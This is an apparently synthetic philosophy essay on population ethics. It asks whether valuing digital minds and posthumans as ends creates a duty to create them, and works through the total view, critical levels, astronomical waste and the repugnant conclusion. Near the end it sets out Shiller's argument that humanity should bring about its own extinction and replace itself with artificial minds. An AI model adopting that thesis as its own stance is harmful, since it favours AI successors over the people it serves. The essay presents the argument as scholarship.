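# Whether Valuing Successor Beings as Ends Implies an Obligation to Create Them

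## Valuing a being as an end and having a reason to create it

A successor being is a posthuman or artificial being that would follow or replace humans as the main bearer of intelligence or value. Many writers hold that such beings, if they existed, would matter for their own sake and not only for their usefulness to humans. Some of these writers conclude that we have a reason, or even a duty, to create them, while others deny that this follows. The dispute belongs largely to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with choices that affect who will exist and how many. Philosophers developed its main arguments from the 1960s on with human children in mind, but the same arguments bear on successor beings.

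### Kinds of successor

A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made by them, that is too different to count as human. Distant descendants whose ancestors rewrote their own genes over many generations might be posthumans, and so might uploads, people whose minds run on a computer after a brain scan. An artificial mind is a mind that runs on built hardware. It doesn't need a human past, since engineers could design one from scratch. An upload is both a posthuman and an artificial mind, and the two categories don't need to be exclusive.

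Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that artificial minds could have lives free of pain and disease, with awareness and understanding beyond the human range. They allow that enhanced or uploaded humans could share some of these goods. But building a new mind avoids the surgery or elaborate drug treatment that altering a living human brain may require, and the risk that a radical change might destroy the person's identity or other features of human nature that people value.

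It is uncertain whether anyone will build a digital mind, which *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) defines as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 50% chance that somebody creates one by 2050 and a 65% chance by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already think digital minds likely or important, so the figures may be too high. But we can ask whether we ought to create a kind of being before knowing whether we can, and assume for argument's sake that an artificial mind would have whatever it takes to matter morally.

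Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways in which successors might exceed humans. A *super-beneficiary* gains far more welfare than a human does from the same resources. They suggest that hardware may become much cheaper to run than a human body is to feed and house, that a mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and that designers could leave out the boredom and tolerance that wear down human pleasures. A *super-patient* has a higher moral status than a human, so its interests would count for more than a human's equally strong interests. This possibility is more controversial. Shelly Kagan, a moral philosopher, thinks that moral status depends on psychological capacities that could go beyond the human level, while others hold that humans already have a full status that nothing could exceed.

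### Moral status and ends in themselves

A being has moral status if its interests matter morally for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal has moral status if there is at least some reason to avoid its suffering for its own sake, regardless of the consequences for anyone else. A car doesn't have moral status because, although we may have good reason not to scratch it, that reason is for its owner's sake.

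Philosophers explain moral status in two ways. Utilitarians hold that a being has moral status if its welfare counts in working out which action is best. Most other moral theorists hold that we have reasons to act for the being's sake, that these reasons can conflict with the best overall result, and that ignoring them wrongs the being. Many of them also speak of *full moral status*, the highest degree, which adult humans have if anyone does. Its central element is a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or making it suffer. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help it and to treat it fairly.

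An *end in itself* is a being that matters for its own sake and may not be treated merely as a means. The phrase comes from Immanuel Kant, who thought that the capacity to set ends by practical reasoning gives every rational being a dignity we must respect. Being an end in itself requires more than having some moral status. Someone might think that a rabbit's pain matters morally but that we may still weigh the rabbit's life against benefits to people. On that view, the rabbit has moral status but is not an end in itself.

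### Reasons and obligations

A *pro tanto reason* is a reason that counts for or against an act but can be outweighed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass somebody, which is a reason not to.

Besides differing in strength, reasons differ in what they do when nothing outweighs them. Sinclair, in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, explains a distinction that the philosopher Theron Pummer uses in his work on rescue. A *requiring reason* counts towards making an act morally required, so it can make it wrong not to act. If you walk past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, the threat to the child's life is a requiring reason to wade in. A *permitting reason* can make an act permissible, by weakening or countering a requiring reason against it,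 without making it wrong to refrain. You have a requiring reason not to push a stranger to the ground, but if pushing him is the only way to save your own life, you may push him. Some facts provide reasons of both kinds. If the push would save a third person from a falling boulder, that can permit the push, and the same sort of fact can also require a rescue.

An act is then *obligatory* when it is the only permissible thing to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* describes the same contrast as one between two kinds of weight, justifying and requiring, which a single reason can have in different amounts. Suppose you could spend some money on a restaurant meal or give it to a charity that would feed five hungry children. Many people think you may eat out, and that your enjoyment makes this permissible. But nobody thinks your enjoyment would oblige you to eat out,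 even if the money would otherwise feed only one child. Your enjoyment has a lot of justifying weight but little requiring weight. So a person can have a good reason to do something and do no wrong by not doing it.

### The inference in four steps

With these terms in hand, the route from the value of successors to a duty to make them looks like this:

1. Successor beings would be ends in themselves.
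2. Whatever is an end in itself gives us reasons.
3. So we have a reason to create successor beings.
4. So we have an obligation to create them.

Even if we accept the first step, the second leaves open whether the reasons are reasons to treat such beings well or reasons to produce them.

If the step is a claim about treatment, it is true almost by definition, because moral status consists in there being reasons to treat a being in certain ways for its own sake. The protections that make up full moral status also concern how a being is treated, and nobody can kill, neglect or short-change a being that never exists. A host has reason to feed everyone who sits down at the table, but this reason has no bearing on how many guests he should invite. On this reading, the third step does not follow.

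The treatment reading can still give people reasons to act before successors exist. A *conditional reason* is a reason to benefit someone that applies only if that being exists or will exist. An engineer who is going to build a mind next year already has conditional reasons to spare it pain, and she can act on them while designing it. But if all her reasons are conditional, the mind's own future good gives her no reason to build it.

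The second step can also be read as a claim about production, meaning that the value of such beings gives us reason to create them. Some kinds of value seem to work this way. If relief from pain is good, we have reason to bring about more of it, even though that relief does not exist yet. On the *total view*, which ranks outcomes by how much welfare they contain in total, a good life adds to the sum whoever lives it, so its value bears on whether to create it. The third step follows from this reading, but the second step is then a substantial claim in population ethics that needs its own argument. It does not follow from the bare idea of an end in itself, which Kant introduced to say how rational beings must be respected.

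According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Shulman and Bostrom's paper, whether we should create digital minds depends partly on whether adding happy people to the world is good. If it is, we should probably create them, since that is a way of making super-beneficiaries. If it is not, the answer depends on what creating them would do for those who already exist.

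The fourth step, from having a reason to create successors to being obliged to create them, needs a further premise. The reason might be a requiring one, or it might only make creating them commendable, like kindness beyond the call of duty. Even a requiring reason gives no obligation where strong enough permitting reasons oppose it, and the burdens of creating someone are an obvious possible source of these. A person can therefore sincerely accept the third step and reject the fourth.

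### The procreation asymmetry and the non-identity problem

Most people already hold views about creating human beings that bear on this question. If a couple know that any child they conceive this year would have a genetic condition that makes life short and full of intense pain, and nothing important is at stake for anyone else, it seems wrong for them to conceive. If instead the child would have the usual joys and sorrows and, on balance, a life worth living, but the couple simply do not want a child, it seems they do nothing wrong by having none.

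The *procreation asymmetry*, which generalises from such judgments, is the claim that we have moral reason not to create miserable lives but no moral reason to create happy ones for their own sake. Earl (2017), in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, credits Jan Narveson with first formulating the two claims, in 1967, and with noticing that they seem odd together. Jeff McMahan named them "the Asymmetry" in 1981. Narveson later summarised the view by saying that we favour "making people happy" and are neutral about "making happy people".

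If the misery a child would suffer counts against creating her, why does the happiness she would enjoy not count in favour? There is a long argument over whether this question has a principled answer. "Happy" and "miserable" are technical terms here. Earl takes a happy life to be one in which the things good for the person outweigh the things bad for her, and a miserable life to be one in which the good things do not make up for the bad. The asymmetry also concerns requiring reasons, so someone who accepts it can still say that creating a happy person is admirable, as long as she does not say that the person's happiness could make it wrong to refrain.

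The asymmetry concerns whether to create anyone. A different puzzle arises when someone will be created and the choice is about whom. Derek Parfit described a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child. She is too young to be a good mother, and the child gets a poor start, though still a life worth living. It seems she ought to have waited several years. But a child born later would have come from a different egg and been a different person. It is therefore unclear for whom her choice was worse, since the child she had would never have existed if she had waited.

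This is the *non-identity problem*, the difficulty of explaining what is wrong with a choice that makes future lives worse when it also determines who will live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the difficulty to combining cases like the girl's with a principle many people find compelling, that "what is bad must be bad for someone". If the principle holds, the girl's choice was not wrong so far as her child is concerned. Some philosophers accept that result, many others reject the principle, and others look for a sense in which the child does have a complaint.

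Parfit's case depends on facts about eggs and sperm that don't apply to artificial minds. A change of design might improve one mind or produce a different mind instead, depending on what makes a mind the same mind. This is unclear even for simple copying. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might count as a new person or as another instance of the old one. Parfit's problem applies to successors wherever the choice of design determines who comes to exist.

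### Three cases

An example with invented numbers helps to keep these questions apart. Suppose that a human life uses 10 units of resources and has a welfare of 50, and that an artificial mind's life uses 1 unit and has a welfare of 80. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it, so both lives are well worth living. The artificial mind is a super-beneficiary because it gets 80 points of welfare per unit of resources, while the human gets 5. A point of its welfare counts exactly as much as a point of the human's, so it is not a super-patient.

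In the *addition case*, 100 spare units can either sustain 100 artificial minds or go unused. Neither option benefits or harms anyone who already exists. The choice only determines whether 100 good lives, with a total welfare of 8,000, come about. The procreation asymmetry applies most directly to this case.

In the *selection case*, somebody will create exactly one being, either one with a welfare of 50 or a different one with a welfare of 80. Creating nobody is not an option, and resources play no part. The case has the same structure as Parfit's example, except that the candidates may include a new kind of mind.

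In the *replacement case*, 100 units will go either to a further generation of 10 humans, with a total welfare of 500, or to 100 artificial minds, with a total of 8,000. Neither group exists yet, so the choice kills no one and takes nothing from anyone alive.

| Case | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | No one; total welfare 0 | 100 artificial minds; total welfare 8,000 |
| Selection | One being at 50 | A different being at 80 |
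| Replacement | 10 humans; total welfare 500 | 100 artificial minds; total welfare 8,000 |

Most of the gap in the replacement case arises because the minds need fewer resources than humans, so more of them can exist, and not because their lives are better. The minds are ten times as numerous as the humans and each is 1.6 times as well off, so their total is sixteen times as large. If each mind fared only as well as a human, at 50, the total would still be 5,000, ten times the humans' total. The 10 to 1 ratio in resources is much smaller than the ratio in an illustration by Shulman and Bostrom, where the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1.

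The welfare figures rest on more assumptions than the resource figures do. The example assumes that the welfare of digital minds would be positive on balance, but Caviola and Saad's respondents reached no consensus on this. It also puts humans and artificial minds on a single scale, which is hard to justify from behaviour alone if welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. In the standard theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a utility function *u* represents the same choices as *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, so we cannot tell from a being's choices whether its life should score 80 or 8. A common scale needs some further basis, such as the intensity of experience, and nobody has yet settled what that basis should be for minds unlike ours.

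## The view that good lives ought to be brought about

Suppose welfare could be measured on a common scale, so that an artificial mind whose life rates 80 would be better off than a human whose life rates 50. The case for creating successors then rests on three premises. A life worth living is good for the one who lives it. A world with more such lives is better than a world with fewer, if all else is equal. We have reason to make the world better. It follows that we have reason to create beings whose lives would be good, and that we ought to create them if nothing outweighs that reason.

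This view rests mostly on the claim that more good lives make a better world. In *Population axiology*, a survey of theories about which populations are better than others, Greaves explains the thought behind this claim, which is that lives worth living are good things and more of a good thing is generally better. You don't have to be a utilitarian to accept this. Greaves argues that any plausible moral theory needs some ranking of outcomes, even if it also recognises rights that limit what we may do to bring about better ones.

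The last step, from a reason to an obligation, is easiest for a traditional utilitarian, who thinks an act is right only if no alternative would produce more value. On that view, it would be wrong to leave the resources unused in the addition case. Other people can also be inclined to agree, because nobody has to give anything up and nobody's rights are at stake. But, as Greaves notes, morality may not require us to bring about the best outcome we can.

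### The total view and the critical level

If *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the lifetime welfare levels of everyone who ever lives, the total view gives an outcome the value

V = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

This is the number of people multiplied by their average welfare.

A *critical-level view* subtracts a constant *c* from each life before adding:

V = (*w*₁ − *c*) + (*w*₂ − *c*) + … + (*w*ₙ − *c*)

A new life now improves the world only if its welfare is above *c*. A life between zero and *c* makes the world worse, even though it is good for the one who lives it. The total view is the special case where *c* is zero. Here are the three cases at several values of *c*:

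| *c* | Addition: 100 minds (no one = 0) | Selection: being at 50 / being at 80 | Replacement: 10 humans / 100 minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 50 / 80 | 500 / 8,000 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 10 / 40 | 100 / 4,000 |
| 60 | 2,000 | −10 / 20 | −100 / 2,000 |
| 82 | −200 | −32 / −2 | −320 / −200 |
| 90 | −1,000 | −40 / −10 | −400 / −1,000 |

In the addition case, creating the minds is better than creating no one as long as *c* is below 80. In the selection case, each option contains one being, so *c* cancels out and creating the better-off being is better by 30 whatever the value of *c*.

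The total view handles the selection case easily, which counts in its favour. Parfit thought that the girl in his example does something as objectionable as a mother who harms a particular child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, a straightforward way to capture this is to say that the best outcome is the one with the greatest quantity of whatever makes life worth living. But a theory could rank the being at 80 above the being at 50 without implying that creating either is better than creating no one, so the selection case can't establish the total view on its own.

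In the replacement case, the value of creating the minds exceeds that of creating the humans by 7,500 − 90*c*, which falls to zero when *c* is about 83.3. When *c* is between 80 and 83.3, creating no one is better than creating the minds, but creating the minds is still better than creating the humans.

The verdict depends much more on the critical level if the minds' lives are less good than the example supposes. If each mind has a welfare of 8, the total view still favours 100 of them over 10 humans, by 800 to 500. A critical level of 5 reverses this, since the minds' value falls to 300 while the humans' falls only to 450. A critical level counts against large populations of modest lives, which may be the kind of population that artificial minds make easy to create.

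### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, applied this sort of reasoning on a cosmic scale. Stars are now radiating energy into empty space. A civilisation with very advanced technology could use that energy to sustain people with worthwhile lives, so every year we take to reach that stage reduces the number of such lives that can ever exist.

The argument assumes that the extra lives would be worth living. Bostrom thinks this assumption is undemanding, because a civilisation able to settle other stars could probably secure at least minimally good conditions. The argument also assumes that value adds up, so that one person's happiness doesn't count for less because many others are happy too, and that a good life doesn't count for less because it comes later. Bostrom thinks the result would still hold if only a significant part of what is good added up in this way, and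 if later lives were modestly discounted.

Bostrom estimates that our local supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars, that engineers could draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from the resources around each, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ per second. These figures imply 10³⁸ simulated human minds at any one time. He concludes that each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. He also gives an estimate for biological humans, for readers who doubt that a computer could run a person. With 10¹⁰ of them around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³, and each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ lives. So if computers can run people, simulated minds make up almost all of the loss.

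Bostrom thinks this means a utilitarian should prioritise reducing existential risk, although it seems to imply that technology should be developed as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays we could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades, so whether civilisation ever reaches the stars matters more than when. On his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He defines an *existential risk* as one that threatens to destroy intelligent life that began on Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. The definition doesn't mention humanity, so a future in which flourishing artificial minds had replaced humans would not clearly count as a failure by this standard, though one in which the replacements had no welfare would.

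Bostrom also considers a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. For her, extinction is bad because it would shorten the lives then in progress by perhaps 40 years on average, which makes it roughly as bad as world poverty or disease. But if there is even a 1% chance that some people now alive will survive to enjoy the resources of the stars, she has a strong reason to want the technology for this before they die, and must balance speed against safety. She therefore has more reason for haste than a utilitarian who cares about total welfare.

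According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers often use the phrase "astronomical waste" for the value lost if expansion fails altogether. Either way, the argument depends heavily on the critical level, *c*. If the lives averaged slightly less than *c*, the 10³⁸ lives would together subtract from the value of the world, and settling the supercluster would be a disaster on the same scale.

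### Nine routes to a super-beneficiary

Bostrom's figures assume minds that need about as much computing power as a human brain. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds could get more welfare than humans from the same resources.

Anyone with spare hardware can copy a program exactly, so a population of digital minds could grow in a fraction of a human lifetime by as much as ours has grown in centuries. Competition might then drive wages down to the cost of running a machine, which could be too little for a human to live on. It might also lead owners to delete older minds and run newer ones on the same hardware, so that very many minds would have short lives when they could have had long ones. If an early death is bad in itself, and not only because of the life it prevents, this would count against the gains from creating more minds.

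The second is a low cost of living. A digital mind does not need a physical house or car, and virtual substitutes are cheap. It also does not age or suffer from pollution. The third is speed. Computer chips already switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and up to a point, doubling a mind's speed might only double its cost. Greater speed gives an existing mind more years of experience, so even someone who sees no value in adding new beings can count this as a benefit.

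Two further routes concern pleasure. Human pleasures are limited. Hunger limits how much we enjoy food, and the pleasure of high status requires that somebody else's status be lower. Designers could make more of a life pleasant. More speculatively, they could make pleasures more intense than any a human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom suggest an evolutionary reason to think such pleasures are possible. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them by nearly as much, so natural selection may have given us pains stronger than our strongest pleasures, an imbalance that designers would not have to copy.

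If welfare consists in getting what you want, a designer could make a mind do well by giving it preferences that are easy to satisfy, such as that there be at least fourteen stars, or that somebody press a certain red button once. Many people will doubt that such a mind is doing well. Some philosophers exclude unreasonable preferences from welfare for this reason, but Shulman and Bostrom reply that a mind could instead want friendship, knowledge and achievement, and get close equivalents in virtual reality using few resources. Making preferences stronger, the seventh route, is less secure because different beings' preferences are hard to put on one scale. A rule that gives every agent's preferences equal weight would count a digital thermostat's preferences as much as a person's.

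Other theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, virtue and friendship, are good for us whatever we feel about them. A digital mind might begin life with extensive moral knowledge and be perfectly motivated to act on it, or pursue an elaborate project for centuries without losing interest.

The last route is the size of the mind. If welfare rises more slowly than the resources minds need as they get larger, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the greatest total welfare, and if it rises faster, a few giant minds would. It would be a coincidence if human size were the best. Much of the human brain also seems to have little to do with welfare. A great deal of it processes detailed visual information, yet blind people are no less aware than sighted people.

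No single theory of welfare makes all nine routes relevant, but Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion needs only one or two of them to work. The ease of copying digital minds and the low cost of running them matter on almost any theory that gives such minds moral status.

### What follows for views that favour creation and views that do not

Shulman and Bostrom write that, on views that give great value to creating good lives, the prospect of super-beneficiaries is immensely attractive, and failing to create them would itself be an existential catastrophe. Once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian would have to transfer all resources to them if everyone would comply, and let humanity die out if humans were no longer useful. Some philosophers treat this as a reason not to create them.

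If instead our duties are only to people who exist, we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and we have a duty not to create them if they would harm existing people. Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject so strict a view, since it also gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A milder view gives extra weight to benefits to existing people but still leaves some reason to create super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom think uncertainty about which view is right can also leave us some reason to create them.

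Views that accept the procreation asymmetry imply that humans should make large sacrifices, if necessary, to avoid creating minds with terrible lives. More surprisingly, some versions also imply that we must keep the net welfare of the future above zero. If the future will contain a lot of suffering anyway, these versions may require us to create enough happy super-beneficiaries to offset it.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. They think digital minds could make the world so rich that humans might find this at least 90% as good as keeping everything. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that there are a million units to divide. Giving them all to artificial minds yields 80,000,000 points of welfare. Reserving 100 units for 10 humans yields 79,992,500, more than 99.99% as much. That is a small loss for a total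 theorist who cares about other people's values or about being mistaken. But the compromise is still 7,500 points worse than the best outcome, the same gap as in the replacement case, so a strict maximiser who is certain of her theory must still think it wrong to keep the ten humans.

These numbers are far from anything likely in the next few decades. Shiller, who has argued for replacing humans with artificial beings that would live better, expects hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude (*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, 2026). He estimates demand from how many people and firms will adopt AI systems for particular roles, such as virtual friends or secretaries, and supply from the number of suitable chips and the share that might run digital minds. He finds that demand is likely to limit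 the number of digital minds before computing power does.

Shiller counts a system as a digital mind if it has enough of certain observable traits, including stable goals, a consistent personality, an ability to learn and general intelligence. He leaves open whether digital minds have experiences. If they have no welfare, a billion of them add nothing to total welfare. Many would also be idle most of the time. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend runs for six hours a week, so a billion of them would have as much active time as about 36 million minds running continuously.

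### The repugnant conclusion

The total view permits any loss in the quality of lives if the number of lives rises enough. Suppose ten billion people have wonderful lives, each with a welfare of 100, for a total of one trillion. Two trillion people with lives barely worth living, each with a welfare of 1, have twice that total, so on this view the second population is better. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*. His original statement, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), applies to any population of at least ten billion very happy people. According to *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Henry Sidgwick had already seen in 1874 that utilitarianism has this implication.

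The problem might arise for successors when engineers choose what kind of minds to build. Suppose they could spend the 100 units in the addition case on 100,000 tiny minds instead, each with a welfare of 1. Their total welfare would be 100,000, far more than the larger minds' 8,000, so the total theorist would have to prefer the tiny minds, even though each would have a meager life.

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, accepts the conclusion and argues for it without assuming the total view. He compares three worlds:

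- World A has a million people at 100.
- World A+ has the same million at 101, and 99 million more at 1.
- World Z has the same 100 million people as A+, all at 3.

A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A is better off in A+ and the added people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because it has more total welfare, higher average welfare and perfect equality. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z must be better than A. A+ still seems better than A if only people who exist in both worlds matter, since those people are better off in A+.

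Huemer also gives reasons to distrust the feeling that Z is worse. We may be asking which world we would rather live in, which ignores how many people each contains. We are also bad at imagining large numbers, so a billion feels much like a million. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, adds that people may picture a life barely worth living as a bad life, when by definition the person living it has reason to be glad of it. These explanations have some force, but they are incomplete, because a person can do the arithmetic and still think Z is worse because it loses everything excellent in A.

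A critical level avoids the original conclusion. If *c* is 10, A has a value of 90 million and Z a value of −700 million. But A+ then has a value of −800 million, so adding people with good lives, while making everyone else happier, has made the world much worse. The view also entails the *sadistic conclusion*, that it can be better to add people with miserable lives than people with good ones. Adding 100 people at 5 lowers the value of the world by 500, while adding 10 people at −20 lowers it by only 300. A similar problem also arises just above the critical level, since 100 million people at 11 have a value of 100 million and so are better than A. Greaves describes this as a dilemma, because raising *c* means that people just above it have better lives, but makes the sadistic conclusion worse.

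The average view, which ranks populations by average welfare, avoids the repugnant conclusion but also entails the sadistic one. The same is true of the variable-value view that Greaves sets out, on which each extra person adds less value as the population grows. *Population Ethics* is more favourable to a *critical range*, a band of welfare levels within which adding a life makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. This avoids both conclusions. Its drawback is that it makes A and Z incomparable, when most people who find the repugnant conclusion repugnant are sure that A is better.

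Several theorems show that no theory can satisfy every principle that people find compelling here, so an awkward implication can't by itself refute the total view. Rejecting the total view also wouldn't eliminate the case for creating successors. In the replacement case, the minds are both better off and more numerous than the humans, so choosing them doesn't sacrifice quality of life for numbers. A critical-level theory with *c* at 60 avoids the repugnant conclusion and still implies that creating the 100 minds is much better than creating no one.

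### Are successors only containers for welfare?

A different objection is that the total view doesn't treat beings as ends. Peter Singer wrote that the view treats sentient beings as if they were receptacles of something valuable, so that it doesn't matter if one breaks as long as its contents can be moved to another without spilling. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Super-beneficiaries seem especially open to this objection because they are defined by how efficiently they turn resources into welfare. If that efficiency is our only reason to create them, it's hard to see how we are valuing them for their own sake.

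Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, replies on behalf of utilitarians. He grants that there would be something perverse about caring only that the universe contains pleasure, and not about the beings who feel it. But a utilitarian can say that pleasure is good because it is good for the one who feels it. If she relieves Bob's pain, she does it for Bob, and if she came to believe that the pain was good for him, she would lose that reason to relieve it.

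The objection might survive in another form. Suppose Connie has enough antidote to save one of two poisoned people, and is as indifferent between them as between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. She seems to be making a moral mistake, even though total welfare is the same whichever person she saves. Chappell agrees, and argues that her mistake is to value only total welfare and treat each person as a means of adding to it. A utilitarian can instead value each person's welfare separately. She would then feel torn between the two people, because either choice leaves someone unsaved whose life mattered in itself.

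Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, quotes Seth Lazar's criticism that the view Chappell rejects is a straw man. Aggregate welfare just is everyone's welfare taken together, so it is hard to see how anyone could value the whole for its own sake and the parts only as means. But *Value Receptacles* gives an example of this attitude. Someone may not care which of his feet is massaged, so long as the massage is equally pleasant. He values pleasure of that kind in general, and each instance matters to him only as part of it. It seems possible, but wrong, to take the same attitude to people.

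In a further concession, Chappell suggests that death is bad partly because it thwarts the plans and projects of the person who dies, and that a utilitarian can count this as a loss beyond the happiness it prevents. On this view, the loss counts against painlessly killing someone and replacing her with a slightly happier person, which a crude total theorist would approve of. If Chappell is right, owners who keep deleting digital minds to make room for slightly happier versions may be making the world worse.

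None of this changes what the total theorist should do in the addition case, where nobody exists to be killed or replaced. She can say that each of the 100 minds would have a good of its own, and that she has a separate reason to want each of those lives. In *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell argues that numbers matter precisely because people are separate, so it is five times as bad for five people to be tortured to death as for one. But it is less clear that we can act for the sake of a being that may never exist. Johann Frick holds that our reasons to benefit people are conditional on their existence. *Against conditional beneficence*, a reply to him, objects that he conflates two ideas, since a reason can concern a particular individual's good without depending on that individual's existence.

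If that is right, a total theorist can value successors as ends in the sense that each matters to her for its own sake, but she can't offer them, or us, the stronger protection Kant had in mind. In the replacement case she will still choose the 100 minds over the 10 humans, though she may regret the loss of the lives the humans would have had.

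## The view that we should create whichever beings would live better

Another argument for creating successors begins with the common view that parents who could have either of two children have some reason to have the one who would live better. If an artificial mind or a posthuman would live better than any human child, the same reason seems to favour creating the successor. The argument doesn't begin by adding up welfare, so it may appeal to people who reject the total view.

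### Procreative beneficence

In 2001, the bioethicist Julian Savulescu proposed the *principle of procreative beneficence*, on which people who are going to reproduce should use the information they have to select a possible child whose life they can expect to be at least as good as that of any other child they could have. *From Abstinence to Assistance* (Teo 2025) discusses a choice between two embryos, A and B. If A would grow into a person with a better life, the parents should implant A. This choice has the same structure as the selection case.

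Savulescu developed the principle with Guy Kahane in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance* (2009). They judge a life by its well-being, not by whether it is normal. A disability counts against a possible life only to the extent that it would make that life worse for that person in those circumstances. The principle therefore doesn't favour a human body or brain for its own sake, which makes it easy to extend to other kinds of being.

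According to Teo, Savulescu now treats the principle as a pro tanto duty. Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, objects that Savulescu's original paper conflates the claim that parents have some reason to want the best for their children with the claim that they are morally obliged to try to produce the best child possible.

Peter Herissone-Kelly, a critic whom Teo discusses, asks whom the choice of A is supposed to benefit. This is the non-identity problem again, since B's life could be worth living too. A defender can reply that the parents' reason doesn't depend on a benefit to anyone in particular, and that a better life is a better thing to bring about. But this reply brings the defender closer to the total view, which also ranks outcomes regardless of whom they are better for.

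The principle applies only to people who will have a child anyway. The 2009 version concerns couples who have decided to have one, and Savulescu and Kahane say they assume this decision in a footnote quoted in *Is there a moral obligation to conceive children*. *Procreative beneficence and in vitro gametogenesis* (Bourne, Douglas and Savulescu, 2012) restates the principle with the same condition. A couple who want no children therefore don't violate it, however happy their children would have been.

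The condition matters in medicine. *Non-invasive prenatal testing for ‘non-medical’ traits* notes that the principle is most intuitive when a couple must choose among embryos. When a woman is already pregnant and considering a termination, it applies mainly if she could have another child instead. *Reclaiming ‘abnormal’ embryos after preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy* discusses fertility patients who have no embryo with the normal number of chromosomes. Their question is now whether it is permissible to attempt a pregnancy with the embryos they have, rather than which embryo is best, and the principle was not meant to answer that question.

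Even someone who accepts *antinatalism*, the view that it is wrong to have children, can accept a rule of selection. They could follow the rule in the selection case and still create nobody in the addition case. Teo derives such a rule from antinatalism without defending antinatalism itself. On this argument, existence always brings some harm or risk of harm, and nobody can consent to it beforehand, so parents who have a child anyway owe that child a great deal. They should at least select the child who can expect to suffer least.

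### The argument for artificial replacement

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, asks whether our descendants should be human at all. His argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we wish.
2. We will be able to leave out the defects that make human lives go badly.
3. We should not improve our own lives at a far greater cost to future generations, even if doing so affects who those generations will be (the *Future Nonmaleficence Principle*).
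4. If so, we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do it at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, again even if this affects who they will be (the *Future Beneficence Principle*).
5. Resources are finite, and artificial creatures could use them to live better lives than humans do, and more efficiently.
6. So once we can design such creatures, we should bring about the extinction of humanity and devote the available resources to creating and sustaining them (the *Artificial Replacement Thesis*).

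Shiller assumes that artificial minds could have consciousness, emotion, creativity, relationships and whatever freedom of the will we have. He thinks it reasonable to guess that we will be able to build minds at least equal to ours by the end of this century. He argues only briefly that artificial consciousness is possible. If networks of neurons control what we do, and artificial parts can do what neurons do, we could build creatures that act as we do. Whether they had experiences would still be open to debate, but there would be considerable pressure to think they did, as there is with animals whose behaviour and mental processes are like ours.

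He assumes that we could leave human defects out of the beings we create because many are products of evolution, which favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive rather than traits that made them happy. Our bodies deteriorate, and we have desires that nothing could satisfy, give in to temptations against our own interests, treat one another cruelly and hold biases against other groups. An engineer building a mind from scratch would not need to copy these defects.

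The Future Nonmaleficence Principle covers cases like global warming. Suppose a generation keeps polluting for its own economic gain. Most of us think the polluters act wrongly, even if the people who later suffer from the warmer climate would not have existed without the pollution. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this verdict has no good reason to reject the Future Beneficence Principle, though he doesn't try to explain why the polluters act wrongly.

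Shiller is suspicious of the distinction between doing and allowing, which would separate polluters, who actively produce a worse future, from people who merely allow one by declining to make sacrifices for their descendants. Shiller thinks the distinction gets much of its appeal from a different one, between what we intend and what we merely foresee. That second distinction doesn't help here because neither principle is about intentions.

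One might instead say that we must not lower anyone's well-being but needn't raise it. This is difficult to apply when our choice determines who will exist, because we then can't lower any particular being's well-being and can only bring about a better-off or worse-off group. In the selection case, "do not create the being at 50" and "create the being at 80" require the same act. A critic could reply that history is already on some course, which we must not make worse but have no duty to improve. Shiller answers that it isn't obvious what this course is when the future depends so much on what we choose.

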